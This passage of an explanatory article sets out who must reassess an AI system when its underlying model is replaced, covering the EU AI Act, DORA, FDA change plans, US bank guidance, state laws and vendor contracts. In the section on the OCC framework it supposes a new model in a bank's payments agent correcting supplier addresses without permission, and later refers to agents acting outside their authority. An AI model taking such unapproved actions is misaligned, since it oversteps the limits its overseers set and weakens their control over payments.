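Builders will have a broader duty to monitor a system after release. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that they must still keep a plan for this monitoring. The Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan, but it must publish guidance by 2 September 2027. A builder that covers model replacements in its plan now will already know what to do when the first one arrives.

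### When is a new model a substantial modification?

Before releasing a high-risk system, its builder must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the builder does the assessment itself. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it (*Article 43*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

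Under Article 3 of the Act, a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* is broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties on their own.

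Replacing the model in a tool that ranks job applicants looks at least as significant as changing the tool's operating system. The new model could rank women lower or give more weight to gaps in employment. The builder could argue that the change doesn't affect compliance if the new model still meets every requirement, but the builder would need tests to show that. In practice, this would mean reassessing the tool even if the law didn't require a formal assessment.

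In June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Schnurr's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* argued that clearer rules would reduce legal uncertainty and put responsibility on the companies best placed to manage the risk. Without clear rules, a cautious builder would record what changed, what it tested and why it did or didn't treat the change as substantial.

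Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that installs a ranking tool in 2026 might lose the exemption if it upgrades the tool's model in 2028. This gives companies a reason to keep an old model longer than is safe, though the provider may force the change by retiring it.

### When does a deployer take on the builder's duties?

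A user can become responsible for a system that it didn't build. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists three ways this can happen:

- The user puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

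The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the invoice agent has learned which suppliers are often in financial trouble, and the manufacturer starts using it to decide which self-employed tradespeople can buy on credit. Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is a high-risk use, so the manufacturer would take on the builder's duties even though neither the model nor the code had changed.

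If the manufacturer had bought the agent, the original builder would then have to help the manufacturer comply by supplying technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But the builder would not have to help if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The manufacturer should therefore read the agent's terms before using it for a new purpose.

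If only the provider changes the model, the user's responsibilities stay the same because the user hasn't modified anything. The builder has to decide whether the change is substantial. It is less clear what happens if the provider made the change without telling the builder. Article 25 also applies to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. Read literally, this could make a provider responsible for a recruitment tool it had never heard of. The legislators probably didn't intend that, and a builder shouldn't rely on it.

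Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties as provider then cover only the modification.

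Few business applications come near that threshold. A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

If the finance department fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 100,000 invoices of 2,000 tokens each, the fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 28,000 times as much. But even a small amount of fine-tuning could be a substantial modification if it changed how a high-risk system treated people.

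### Changes approved in advance

The AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, these systems do not need a new assessment for changes that their builder determined in advance and recorded in the original documentation. A tool that ranks job applicants and adjusts its scores each month based on recruiters' feedback might qualify.

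The exception is harder to apply to a replaced model, because the tool hasn't learned anything. But the general definition of a substantial modification excludes any change foreseen in the original assessment, whether or not the system learns. A builder might therefore state in the assessment that it will move to newer models from the same provider if they pass certain tests. The Act doesn't settle whether that is specific enough, since the builder can't describe the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet.

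The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed system. A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market a device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

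For example, the plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it for a new brand of scanner if the software still detects at least 95% of strokes. If the software used a hosted general-purpose model and the provider replaced that model, the device maker, not the hospital, would have to decide whether the plan covered the change. The plan probably wouldn't cover it, because the maker had not described the new model or chosen when to adopt it. So a maker has good reason to keep its own copy of the weights or use a pinned version.

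Usama and Qadir point out that the European and American exemptions both assume someone can show that an update changed only what it was supposed to change. They knew of no earlier method for showing this with language models. The narrow updates they tested often had effects well beyond their declared scope, so the stroke software's plan should also include scans whose results should not change.

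### Banks and insurers in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology that banks, insurers and most other financial firms use, including what they buy from others. It applies to digital services that a supplier provides continuously, which should include a hosted language model, though it has no separate rules for language models.

DORA is the clearest about who must reassess. A financial firm remains fully responsible for its compliance when it relies on a supplier. Article 8 requires all but the smallest firms to assess the risk after every major change to their systems or to the processes that support their business. Article 9 requires them to test and approve changes to software in a controlled way. An insurer that used something like the invoice agent to pay claims would have to reassess it if the provider replaced the model and the change was major.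 DORA doesn't specify how different a model must be for the change to count as major.

For important functions, DORA also requires the contract with the supplier to include notice periods, audit rights and an exit plan. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. These levels often measure availability and response time, so a new model could meet them while approving the wrong claims. An insurer could close this gap by adding a measure of accuracy to the service levels, such as results on a fixed set of old claims.

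### American banks

In the United States, bank regulators published guidance in 2011 on managing the risk of models, mostly statistical ones such as those that predict loan defaults. It recommended reviewing each model at least once a year and validating material changes. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced that guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the timing of validation depends on factors including how a bank uses a model and how often and how much the model changes.

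The new guidance has sensible advice for a bank that doesn't control its model. It recommends validating a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the code secret, monitoring whether the model remains accurate and suitable, and looking at risks that could affect several models at once, such as a shared data source. But a footnote excludes generative AI and agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

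*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms the exclusion. It also says the guidance is not enforceable and is most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about how banks use generative AI and agents.

The guidance excludes these models, but they are still subject to supervision. The same footnote tells banks to use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls, and regulators can still act against unsafe practices. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that in June examiners were already asking about vendors, their subcontractors and "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)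 reports that by October they also wanted to know whether banks could track and audit an AI agent's decisions. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI and agents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements and that banks don't have to use it to assess themselves. But the framework says a single validation may not be enough when model updates, prompts or a third party's changes can alter a system's behaviour.

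According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank "may document" again after a material change what the system is for, which data it can use and when a person must review its work. The framework suggests writing these limits so the bank can test them. An action outside the approved purpose may count as a failure of the bank's controls even if it turned out well. For example, if a new model in a bank's payments agent started correcting suppliers' addresses without permission, the bank could treat this as a failure even if every correction was right.

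The framework puts more weight on what an agent can do than on how advanced it is. In one of the OCC's examples, a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may sort uses into four tiers using seven factors, including the agent's autonomy and whether an action is reversible. By that standard, raising an agent's payment limit could justify a new review more clearly than replacing its model would.

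No federal rule specifically requires an American bank to reassess an agent when the provider replaces its model. But an examiner might ask how the bank learned of the change, and a bank that couldn't answer would be in a weak position. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticized the April guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agents themselves. The November framework gives them a better idea of what examiners will look for, but not of how much testing is enough.

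### What California and New York give a deployer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies one. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

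New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

A deployer can use the published reports to check whether a provider allows its intended use, or to see that the provider considers a new version substantially different. But the laws don't require a provider to keep an old version available or warn customers individually, and they don't give customers a right to sue over a breach. Providers send incident reports to the state, and most faults that would worry a finance department, such as a model paying every invoice twice, would normally be far too small to require one.

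### What contracts settle

Since the law leaves most of these matters open, a deployer's rights depend largely on its contracts. The providers have published commitments to give notice before retiring a model and to offer access to a fixed version, though Anthropic's promise of a fixed version is firmer than Google's. These commitments don't cover whether the model will do the deployer's work correctly.

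A company that buys a finished application also faces the risk that its vendor may change the model. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that the law firm Polsinelli warns that a vendor can switch models or add agents under a contract that predates them. The firm recommends an addendum that requires notice of material changes and incidents, gives the customer audit rights and covers liability for errors. The firm also advises banks, in National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, to develop procedures for responding to AI incidents. The gap Polsinelli describes is real, although law firms earn money from writing such documents.

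If the manufacturer bought its invoice agent from a software company, the contract could cover four points:

- **Notice.** The shadow run and small release take about 32 calendar days, so 30 days' notice of a new model would be too short. The contract should also define a material change to include new default settings, filters and fallback models.
- **Version access.** The vendor keeps the old model available until the manufacturer has finished testing, or stops the agent if it can't.
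- **Incident reports.** The vendor reports any fault that could have affected payments, with the dates and the model version, so that the department can search its own records.
- **Liability.** The contract states who pays if an unannounced change sends money to the wrong account.

Mayer Brown also suggests that the contract specify the agent's permissions and require a formal change procedure for any increase in its access or autonomy. For higher-risk uses, the parties might agree that the vendor must report every action outside the agent's authority but owes compensation only for serious breaches. That would suit the finance department, which needs to review blocked attempts even when they cost nothing.

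A vendor can't safely promise more notice than it gets from its own provider. If Google reroutes requests to a newer model without warning, a software company that relies on Google can't give the manufacturer 45 days to test the replacement. The software company could still promise to suspend automatic payments until the manufacturer approves the new model.

Vendor contracts also tend to cap liability at twelve months of fees, according to an opinion piece in American Banker. Suppose the agent costs six cents per invoice, or €6,000 a year, and an unannounced change leads to 100 wrong payments of €500 each. The manufacturer would lose €50,000 and could recover at most €6,000, and only if it showed that the vendor had broken the contract. Insurance may not cover the rest, because standard policies leave significant gaps for generative AI.

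The EU AI Act will eventually strengthen the builder's position for high-risk systems. Article 25 requires the builder and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some supply contracts, which Schnurr thinks could help make information sharing common practice.

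The requirement for a written agreement exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. A builder that downloads a model's weights may therefore need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with, and an ordinary open-source licence is unlikely to contain the necessary terms.

Most small customers have to accept a large provider's standard terms. They may have more influence over the vendor that sells them the finished application, especially before they sign. If the vendor refuses to give notice of model changes, the manufacturer can still rely on its own software check of account numbers.
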